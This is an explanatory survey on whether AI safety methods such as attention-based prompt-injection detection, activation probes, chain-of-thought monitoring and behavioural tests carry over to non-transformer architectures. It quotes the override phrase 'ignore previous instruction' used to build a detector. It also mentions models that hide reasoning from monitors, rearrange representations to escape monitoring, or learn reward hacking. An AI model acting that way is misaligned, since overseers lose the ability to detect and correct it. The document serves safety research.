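# How much AI safety research would survive a move away from the standard transformer

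## What a standard transformer is and which safety methods use its parts

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of it now concerns large language models, programs that continue a text one piece at a time. Nearly all of these models are based on a neural network design called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Some safety methods need only a model's input and output text. Others involve reading particular components inside the transformer, so they cannot be used on a model that lacks those components.

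If many safety results depend on one design, a single change of design can devalue them together, however sound each one was. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of ways to make language models safer by examining their internals, lists among its limitations that the techniques it covers may not generalise to networks with a different architecture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and found that researchers had developed and tested its methods mostly on transformer language models. This is partly because the transformer consists of separate modules that add their results together, which makes it easier to analyse than many alternatives.

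### One token through the network

A standard transformer is a language model that generates text one token at a time, using a stack of layers that each have softmax attention and a feed-forward network. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For simplicity, suppose every word is one token, and a text mentions "Mrs Jones" on its first page and reaches "Mrs" again much later. The model has to predict what follows the second "Mrs".

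It begins by swapping the token for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Write $h_{\ell}$ for the vector after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues give the work of one layer as

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{FF}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

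where Attn is the attention step and FF the feed-forward step. Nothing in these equations overwrites the vector. The final result is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers added, so a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to a given prediction. A good deal of interpretability work starts from that sum.

Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. Each layer contains several attention heads, units that let each token look up and copy information from earlier tokens. A head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, which encodes what the token is looking for; a key, which encodes what it offers to others; and a value, which holds the content to copy. For the token at position $t$, the head compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every position up to and including $t$:

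$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The output $o_t$ is a weighted sum of stored values, with positive weights that softmax makes add up to one. Because softmax uses exponentials, one close match can get nearly all the weight, and the head then copies the value stored for a single earlier token almost exactly.

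The model can use two attention heads to complete "Mrs" with "Jones". The first, in an early layer, adds to the vector for "Jones" the information that "Mrs" came just before it. The second, in a later layer, gives the new "Mrs" a query that matches this information and copies "Jones" to that position. Together the heads form an induction circuit, one of the best-known circuits. A circuit is a set of model components shown to carry out a particular task together.

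The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, which attention reads at each step. The cache grows with every token. Using the formula in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attention designs, a model with 32 layers, eight stored heads per layer, 128 numbers per key or value and two bytes per number needs about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. The number of comparisons needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length. This growth in memory and computation is the main reason engineers keep trying to replace softmax attention.

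The feed-forward network comes after attention and processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original length. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward networks transform it and retrieve facts.

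After the top layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Models that reason at length use this loop to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Within the network, information moves only upward. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a token the model has written. The model therefore has to use the text for any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can fit.

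### Ways to depart from the design

Linear attention and sparse attention change how a model moves information between tokens, while recurrent depth changes how much it can compute without writing out intermediate steps. These two kinds of change have different consequences for safety work. Mixture of experts, the most familiar variant, makes neither change and instead alters the feed-forward step.

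Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that it is formally equivalent to an idea from the early 1990s, in which one network programs another by adding small updates to its weights. *ParaTTT* (2026) gives the simplest form. The memory is a matrix $S_t$, and each token updates and then reads it:

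$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The product $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is a matrix in which each entry is one number from the value times one number from the key. Multiplying out the readout gives $\sum_{i \le t} v_i (k_i \cdot q_t)$, which is again a weighted sum of values, but without the softmax. Removing the softmax lets the model add these products into one matrix and discard the individual keys and values.

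An example with three tokens is enough to show the effect. Each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the memory is a row of two numbers, both initially zero.

| Token | Key | Value | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 20 | (10, 20) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 30 | (28, 44) |

After two tokens, the query (1, 0) returns 10, the value token 1 stored. After the third token, the same query returns 28, because part of token 3's value has been added to token 1's. No other query can undo the mixing. A text of only two tokens, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 28 and 44, leaves the same memory, so nobody can tell from the memory alone which text the model read. A KV cache would keep the three key-value pairs separate, and softmax attention with a strong enough query in the direction (1, 0) would return a value very close to 10.

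Interference starts at the third token because at most two keys of two numbers each can avoid overlapping. Real models use much larger matrices, but *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) makes the general point that the shape of the memory fixes its capacity and that interference is unavoidable beyond it. Better update rules reduce the interference. Some shrink the old memory a little before each write, so that stale content fades. Schlag and colleagues proposed a correction rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. In the example, the memory returns 22 for the third key, so the full-strength version of the rule adds 8 instead of 30 and leaves (14.8, 26.4). Token 3 then reads back as exactly 30 and token 1 as 14.8, which is closer to 10 but still a blend.

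State-space layers such as Mamba come from a different branch of mathematics but share this property, so "linear attention" includes them here. Many designers keep some exact lookup by building hybrid models, which combine linear-attention layers with fewer softmax-attention layers.

Sparse attention is a milder change. Each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, and most versions apply the usual softmax to those. The selection may follow a fixed pattern, such as the most recent few thousand tokens, or come from a small scoring module trained for the purpose. Most versions keep the KV cache intact, so individual tokens remain retrievable in principle. But some merge neighbouring entries, and Tan and colleagues note that this loses detail about individual tokens.

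In a mixture of experts, each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. A small component called a router picks them using the token's current vector and blends their outputs. Barez and colleagues report layers with eight to more than 256 experts. "Sparse model" usually refers to this arrangement, which is independent of sparse attention.

Recurrent depth means running the same layers several times on a token before producing output, and a model built this way is a looped transformer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the effective depth as

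$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \cdot L_{\text{loop}},$$

where $L_{\text{fixed}}$ counts the layers that run once, $L_{\text{loop}}$ the layers inside the loop and $T$ the number of passes. Four fixed layers and eight looped ones make a depth of 12 at one pass and 68 at eight passes, with no additional parameters. Developers can train such a model over a range of loop counts and choose the number when they run it, as *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes. The inside of a looped transformer still looks familiar: *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats it as ordinary transformer blocks acting on a residual stream. What grows is the model's opaque serial depth, the longest run of step-by-step computation it can do without passing through readable text.

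### What safety methods assume

Safety methods differ in how much of this machinery they need. Sorting them by their most demanding assumption gives five groups.

Methods in group 1 need attention patterns or a KV cache. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is given to process, such as an email it should summarise. They found that in certain heads, the last token of a normal prompt attends strongly to the user's instruction, but under attack this attention shifts to the injected one. To find those heads, they ran 30 random sentences through the model, with and without an added "ignore previous instruction" line, and measured each head's attention to the original instruction. They kept a head only if its average without the line, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its average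 with the line, plus four standard deviations. The detector flags a prompt as an attack when these heads' attention to the user's instruction falls below a threshold. The method needed no training and worked on five open models of up to nine billion parameters. Group 1 also includes circuits made of attention heads, such as the induction circuit.

Group 2 needs a residual stream or other readable activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The standard tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from those activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe multiplies each token's vector by a learned set of weights and averages the results.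 Since the model computes the vectors anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. When the team passed a prompt to a full language model only if the probe was unsure, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Two other tools need the same access. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and they train sparse autoencoders to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

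The methods in group 3 require the model to reason in text. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads this chain of thought for signs that the first model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drew attention to this as a safety opportunity. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways this can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that no reader can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. Architecture most directly affects omission, because a model that can do more of its reasoning internally has less need to write it down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists a move to reasoning inside the network as one way the opportunity could disappear.

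The methods in Group 4 require only that developers train the model by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors on training data. These methods are data interventions, which alter the training data to change a model's dispositions or knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them further in a shorter second stage, and varied what the data contained about AI. In one version, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. That model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained without the added documents. On scenarios from textbooks, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.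 The intervention required no change to the architecture.

The test behind those percentages belongs to group 5, behavioural evaluation, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The test therefore works on any system that can read a question and pick an answer. Tice and colleagues used another language model to help write 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own preferences. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats.

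| Group | What the method assumes | Example | Design change that threatens the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention patterns or a KV cache | Detecting prompt injection from the attention of selected heads | Linear attention, in every layer that adopts it |
| 2 | A residual stream or other readable activations | Probes for cyberattack requests | None of those above, as long as researchers can reach the activations |
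| 3 | Reasoning written as text | A second model that reads the chain of thought | Recurrent depth, if it lets the model leave steps out of the text |
| 4 | Training by gradient descent on data | Adding documents about well-behaved AI | None of those above |
| 5 | Only inputs and outputs | Two-option scenario questions | None of those above |

### Two meanings of "transfer"

The table ranks methods by how easily they can still be run on a new architecture, not by whether what researchers learned with them on the old one is still true. People may mean either when they say that a method transfers. Inspecting the new design is often enough to tell whether a method can run, but finding out whether an earlier result holds takes a new experiment.

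In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) applied the prompt-injection detector to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a hybrid model in which they could read full attention weights only at every fourth layer, ten layers in all. They could not reuse a list of heads from another model, so they repeated the selection procedure and got 19 heads. The adapted detector separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. For attacks that the model resisted, the AUROC was 0.691. The link between diverted attention and successful attacks thus appeared again in the layers they could read. The experiment doesn't show what the linear-attention layers were doing. Without an otherwise identical standard transformer for comparison, it also can't show how much the missing attention weights reduced the detector's accuracy.

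A method can also run as before but give a result that means something different. Researchers often test a circuit with activation patching, in which they replace one internal vector with a vector from a different input and observe how the output changes. Barez and colleagues point out that in a mixture of experts, the replacement may cause routers in later layers to select different experts. The output then changes partly because of the patched vector and partly because different experts processed the input, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

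Findings can fail to carry over even when the architecture stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that, within a single model, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes for truthfulness scored near zero at the final layer in deceptive contexts when trained only on contexts where the model complied, but scored a perfect 1 when trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts. The information was present, but the first probes had learned the wrong way to read it. If a probe fails on a hybrid or looped model, researchers therefore have to rule out a mismatch between training and test contexts before concluding that the architecture is at fault.

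The same caution applies to methods that don't use the network's internals. Researchers call a method architecture-agnostic when they can apply it without knowing how the network is built. Data interventions and behavioural evaluations both qualify, but their results may still change with the architecture. Researchers measured the fall from 45% to 9% on 6.9-billion-parameter transformers. A team could add the same documents to a looped model's training data and ask it the same 4,174 questions, but they would have to measure the size of the effect again and check whether the model's choices between two printed options still predict much about its behaviour on real tasks.

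## Will work on transformer internals keep its value? Two views

Researchers disagree about how much of the work on attention heads, circuits and activations would outlast the standard transformer. Pessimists expect a new design to break the tools and invalidate the conclusions people have drawn. Optimists expect a new network trained on similar data to learn much the same things, so researchers would mainly have to find them again in a different place.

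### The pessimistic view

Matt Farr and colleagues at Groundless, a research group, set out the pessimistic view in *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC). They argue that mechanistic safety work relies on two unstated assumptions. The first, "fixity of structure", is that the internals of AI systems will stay stable enough, as the systems become more capable, for today's methods of studying them to remain useful. The second, "reliability of extrapolation", is that researchers can use what they find in those internals to make dependable claims about safety.

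Suppose a team finds a direction in a model's residual stream that becomes active when the model deceives someone. If structure is fixed, the same search will find a similar direction in the next generation of models. If extrapolation is reliable, a monitor on this direction will also detect deception in situations the team never tested. Either assumption can fail without the other. A new architecture might have no residual stream to search. Or the direction might still be there, but the model might deceive in a way that doesn't involve it, which could happen without any change of architecture.

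Farr and colleagues use "substrate" to mean the layer that people take for granted while they work on the layer above. Someone who studies a model's weights assumes a fixed architecture, and the architecture's designers assumed a certain kind of chip. To make the idea more precise, they borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. A cash register, for example, computes sums by running an algorithm on particular gears. The algorithm might be base-ten arithmetic, although binary would give the same totals. The algorithm and the gears together make up the substrate. A language model's task is to predict the next token, and the transformer is part of its substrate.

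Two systems can therefore do the same job even though understanding one helps little with understanding the other. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any computer program. But an engineer who understood a program running on that grid would not find it much easier to debug the same program on a laptop. Farr and colleagues accept that people can translate between substrates, but argue that each translation takes skilled work that no general formula can replace.

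Farr and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe changes. The mildest changes only the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and external memory. Probes built to detect a model's goals may find nothing if the system starts keeping its goals in an external file. A larger change comes when human designers adopt a new architecture. Ali and colleagues (2024) showed that the computation in Mamba amounts to a hidden form of attention, but they had to alter existing transformer tools before they could use them on it. Farr and colleagues regard changes of this size as minor so far. They worry more about architectures that AI systems design and people only partly understand. Their last scenarios go beyond architecture, to systems that modify themselves, rearrange their representations to escape monitoring, or cause harm together although each is safe alone.

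Farr and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment as a warning about machine-made designs. Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which varies a design at random and keeps the best results, to configure a chip to distinguish two audio tones. Some parts of the final circuit were essential even though no path connected them to the input or output, because they influenced neighbouring parts electromagnetically. An automated search can evidently exploit effects that human analysts would not think to examine. This doesn't establish that AI-designed language models would be equally strange, since developers could make ease of interpretation one of the goals of the search. Farr and colleagues doubt that many developers would do so, because a company that insists on legible models may fall behind its competitors.

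Researchers from more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and universities share this worry in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They found that the vast majority of research in the field concerned only convolutional image models and two kinds of text transformer, BERT and GPT. They treat whether methods transfer to other architectures and whether conclusions do as separate open questions. Some methods have already moved from transformers to state-space models. Conclusions are harder to judge, because people who study only transformers cannot tell which of their observations hold for neural networks in general.

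How much a change of architecture would matter depends on the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that if the hypothesis is false, the field may be wasting substantial effort by studying small models or one model at a time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) says that researchers lack a coherent theory of when a claim about one model's mechanisms should hold for another.

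### The optimistic view

Some interpretability researchers reply that the first language model will be much harder to understand than later ones. Nobody knows how to write a program that speaks English without machine learning, and nobody can fully explain how even GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, does it. These researchers compare explaining such a system to understanding an alien mind, after which a second alien mind would be much easier. It would then matter little if the methods that worked on the first model applied only to transformers. The argument is about systems with advanced language. Understanding an image classifier would be a much smaller step, since image classifiers seem far less capable.

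Whether work on transformers makes the next architecture easier to understand depends on why transformers are hard to understand. If the main difficulty is learning what concepts a language model uses and how it combines them, the answer should help with any later model that uses similar concepts. If the difficulty is tracing a computation through thousands of attention heads, researchers would face much of it again with an architecture that moves information between tokens in a new way.

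Other researchers agree that architecture-specific methods are acceptable, but they see generality as a weak sign that a method is principled, even if nobody plans to use it on another architecture. Different architectures trained on the same data may learn similar algorithms. If they do, a method that barely refers to the architecture is more likely to be picking out the algorithm itself rather than a quirk of how one network runs it.

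People who ask for general methods are often sceptical that language models will lead to the most capable AI. If they are right, research tied closely to language models will explain systems that differ in kind from the ones that matter most. Some of the work would still transfer, and asking how well each type would transfer is more useful than arguing about architecture-dependence as a whole.

Another reply is that people may need to understand only one model at a given level of ability to get the safety benefit, as long as there is a good case for using that model. Developers could then keep a familiar architecture because researchers understand it, and they would know what they would lose by changing it. But this only works if developers accept the drawbacks of keeping it, and Farr and colleagues expect competition to discourage that.

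The most detailed optimistic argument concerns sparse decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, in which researchers interpret each component from the contexts that activate it. Its supporters give three reasons to expect it to work on very different AI systems. First, any general system needs only a little of its knowledge at a time. A model correcting French grammar doesn't need most of what it knows about chemistry, so the sparsity comes from the world rather than from the transformer. Second, people find it easier to follow a handful of active components than thousands. Third, if different systems learn similar representations, researchers could translate an unfamiliar component into the concepts of a language model they already understand. They might also train a translator that turns the new system's activations into English.

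These reasons support some tools more than others. Improvements to sparse autoencoders that address general problems of decomposition should carry over. Steering vectors might too, but even supporters of the argument don't see as strong a reason to expect it. The translation step depends entirely on shared representations, and whether those exist is an empirical question.

### What survived the last change of architecture

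In the one precedent, transformers displaced recurrent networks in language processing, mainly the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text in order and carries a state forward from word to word. Over roughly the same period, interpretability researchers who had begun with convolutional image networks turned to language models.

The general ideas carried over from older networks to transformers. Researchers had described image networks in terms of features, such as curve detectors, and circuits that build complex features from simpler ones, and they now look for both in transformers. They had also trained probes on the intermediate layers of older networks, and disabled or altered internal units to see how the output changed. Activation patching continues that causal approach. Even some specific measurements are still in use. Li and colleagues (2016) matched units in two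 image networks by how strongly their activations correlated, Bau and colleagues (2019) did the same in recurrent translation networks, and others have since applied the method to transformers and Mamba.

Knowledge of older networks also shaped newer ones. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image networks in 2013 to build a better image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state-space models, including H3 and BASED. A finding about one architecture can help designers give the next one an ability it would otherwise lack. This benefits capability at least as much as safety, but it means a circuit finding can be useful for a network without attention heads.

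Findings about particular units did not carry over to transformers. Knowing the position of a curve detector in an image network doesn't help researchers decide where to look in a transformer. The same is true of units identified in recurrent language models, such as one that tracked whether a product review was positive. Tools for displaying or decomposing an LSTM's state could not be applied, because a transformer has no such state. Farr and colleagues cite this as a case in which new information flows undercut the assumptions of existing tools. Linear-attention layers have since brought back a running state, so some of those older ideas may become useful again.

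The move from LSTMs to transformers fits a moderate version of either view, because the concepts and types of experiment lasted, while the catalogues of findings and the specialised software mostly did not. It is weaker evidence about safety, since few if any working safeguards relied on model internals at the time. Potts wrote in August 2025 that interpretability had yet to provide a clear safety success, and that safety gains had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. Google now runs probes in Gemini, however, so another change of architecture would put safeguards built on model internals at risk.

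### Do different networks learn the same representations?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. The training images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the world that produced them corresponds to the objects.

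To compare two networks, the team gave them the same $n$ inputs and listed, for each input, the $k$ others that a network represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of input $i$ in networks A and B. Because the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, it can compare networks with different designs and with vectors of different lengths.

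Huh and colleagues applied this to 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. Models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. The team then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. A later replication used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs. At those settings, 0.16 means that between one and two neighbours in ten match, compared with about one in a hundred for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

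They offer several reasons why architecture might matter less as models improve. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Larger networks, whatever their design, are more likely to be able to express the best solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. For one family of training methods, which learn to recognise whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together, they derived the result of ideal training:

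$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c.$$

The left side is the similarity between the network's vectors for $a$ and $b$. The right side compares how likely $a$ is near $b$ with how likely $a$ is in general, plus a constant $c$. Nothing on the right depends on the network, so two architectures that reach this optimum must have the same similarity for every pair.

The proof assumes that each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, which is rarely true. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, and no photograph shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means. Consistent with this, the representations of vision and language models were more alike when the captions were more detailed. Huh and colleagues also mention another possible explanation for convergence, which is that AI researchers share habits and goals and favour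 designs that suit the available chips. Similarities that come from those habits would not help predict the representations of a network developed in a different way.

### Later criticism of the convergence evidence

The main statistical criticism, from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), is that larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, and its score for unrelated networks grows roughly with $d/n$, the number of dimensions in the vectors divided by the number of inputs. The neighbour score has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer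 networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high best score by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and to repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layer. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

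$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score and 1 its maximum. If shuffled data can reach 0.4, for instance, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

On 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the paired networks were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on these local neighbourhoods.

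That result is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the global trend, which leaves convergence of the whole structure an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of score differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but treats what the networks converge towards as unsettled.

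This difference affects how easily safety tools such as probes can be transferred between networks. If two networks agree on their whole structure, a linear map could translate the direction a probe reads in one into the matching direction in the other. If only their neighbourhoods match, a linear map might not be enough, and researchers might need a more complicated map or a new probe.

Some researchers have tried to translate between embedding spaces, the vector spaces in which models represent their inputs, without paired data. A translator trained on paired data can learn from the vectors that both models assign to the same sentence. Without such pairs, it has to align unmatched collections of vectors by their overall shape, which is only possible if the shapes are similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of convergence between vision and language models, cites a prominent example,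 *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025). Translating between a standard transformer and, say, a linear-attention model would show more about the role of architecture, because success between two transformers could be partly due to their common design.

Comparing pictures with captions is a hard test. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree with each other far less than models of the same type do. Two language models with different architectures read the same kind of data, so they should have more in common than one would infer from the score of 0.16.

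However, some of the similarity between language models may come from the transformer itself. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612 after training, whereas randomly initialised models scored 0.864. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the similarity reflects the shared architecture. The two scores don't show how large that part is, because training could remove one kind of similarity while creating another. The paper also found that agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Models can therefore represent a question similarly even when they work out the answer differently.

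### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

A more direct test of the optimistic view compares two language models with different architectures and the same training data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this with Pythia, a 12-layer transformer of 160 million parameters, and a 24-layer Mamba model of 130 million. Both used the same training text and divided it into tokens in the same way. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, with 24,576 features each, and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they looked for the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations $v_j$ followed it most closely:

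$$\rho_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}\left(v_i^{\mathrm{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\mathrm{Mamba}}\right).$$

A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall exactly together. To see how much of any mismatch was due to architecture, the team also compared two Pythia models trained from different random starts, and two sets of sparse autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
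|---|---|
| Individual neurons, Pythia and Mamba | Close to 0 |
| Features, Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features, two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Features, two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average match only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature from the middle of Pythia usually matched one near the middle of Mamba. The team reached the same conclusion when they repeated the experiment with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer. They also found that Mamba completes repeated phrases with a procedure much like the induction circuit, though it has no attention heads.

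This is the best support for the optimists here, but searching for the best match inflates the averages. Mamba's 24 layers supplied twice as many candidates as the second Pythia did, so the small gap between 0.74 and 0.76 may understate the effect of architecture. Inflation cannot explain most of the result, since the neuron comparison also took the best match and found almost nothing.

The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. For more complex features, the best correlation was typically between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these pairs responded to the same theme but differed in which examples activated them most strongly. Complex features also matched less well between two Pythia models, so architecture is not the only cause of the weaker matches. But the features that interest safety researchers, such as signs of deception,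 are probably closer to the complex end. Wang and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders recover only some of a network's features, and the ones they miss may differ more between models. The models compared were also tiny by current standards.

Two networks with matching features may still combine them differently. This is easier to study in small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* studied such tasks and found several mechanisms behind a single behaviour, which became visible only after the researchers had examined many networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with different architectures all learned an approximate version of the same abstract method, although their low-level mechanisms differed. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.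 The method works with remainders. Divided by 3, the numbers 9 and 5 leave 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Divided by 4, they leave 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The answer is 2 because it is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases.

Which view this supports depends on the kind of knowledge a safety method needs. Someone who wants to know the general procedure a network follows could reuse the result on a new architecture, but someone who wants to monitor or disable the components that carry out that procedure would have to find them again.

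### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect some findings to transfer and others not to, so a single success can't settle the disagreement. One option is to train a standard transformer and a model with a modified architecture on the same data, at a realistic size, and compare only complex features that matter for safety. Optimists should expect these features to match about as well as they do between two transformers with different random starting weights. Pessimists should expect a worse match, and expect it to worsen as designs move further from the transformer.

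If the features do match and researchers rebuild a deception probe on the new model, the optimistic argument implies that the probe's warnings will be about as trustworthy as before in situations outside its training set. Farr and colleagues would expect more failures there, even if the probe did well in the laboratory. A fair test would again need a comparable standard transformer as a control.

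Another way to test the two views is to measure how much work it takes to explain the same behaviour in a new architecture. If the first language model is the hardest to understand, a team that has explained a behaviour in a transformer should need much less time to explain it in a hybrid model, and even less for the next design. If experts have to rework the explanation for each architecture, they will save little time, and the research will fall behind once new architectures arrive faster than people can study them.

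The two kinds of architectural change should also have different effects. Wang and colleagues tested models that move information between tokens in a new way, and most features survived. The arguments for convergence give good reason to expect a model with recurrent depth to represent the same concepts, but much less reason to expect it to go through the same steps, and pessimists would look for the largest losses there. Architectures designed by AI systems would test the explanation for convergence. Those networks should learn familiar features if similar data and tasks cause convergence, but the similarity should weaken if it owes more to the habits of human designers.

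## The case for relying on data, training objectives and behavioural tests

Some researchers don't want their work to depend on how closely the next architecture resembles the transformer, so they favour methods that act on the training data, the behaviour that training rewards, or the finished model's outputs. These methods can be used with any architecture, which makes them the safer choice for anyone who doubts that the standard transformer will last.

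The case is simplest for behavioural evaluations, because developers can run existing tests for dangerous abilities or deception on a new architecture without changing the tests. They can also reuse automated auditors such as Anthropic's Petri, in which one language model invents a situation and plays the user over many turns, while another scores the conversation for signs of misconduct.

Supporters make a similar argument about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the result. They argue that much of the value lies in asking a good question and finding a way to answer it. Researchers or their AI coding assistants can then repeat the experiment on a different network. Anthropic, for example, found that models that learned reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) in its production training environments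 also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, outside a production setting, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their code.

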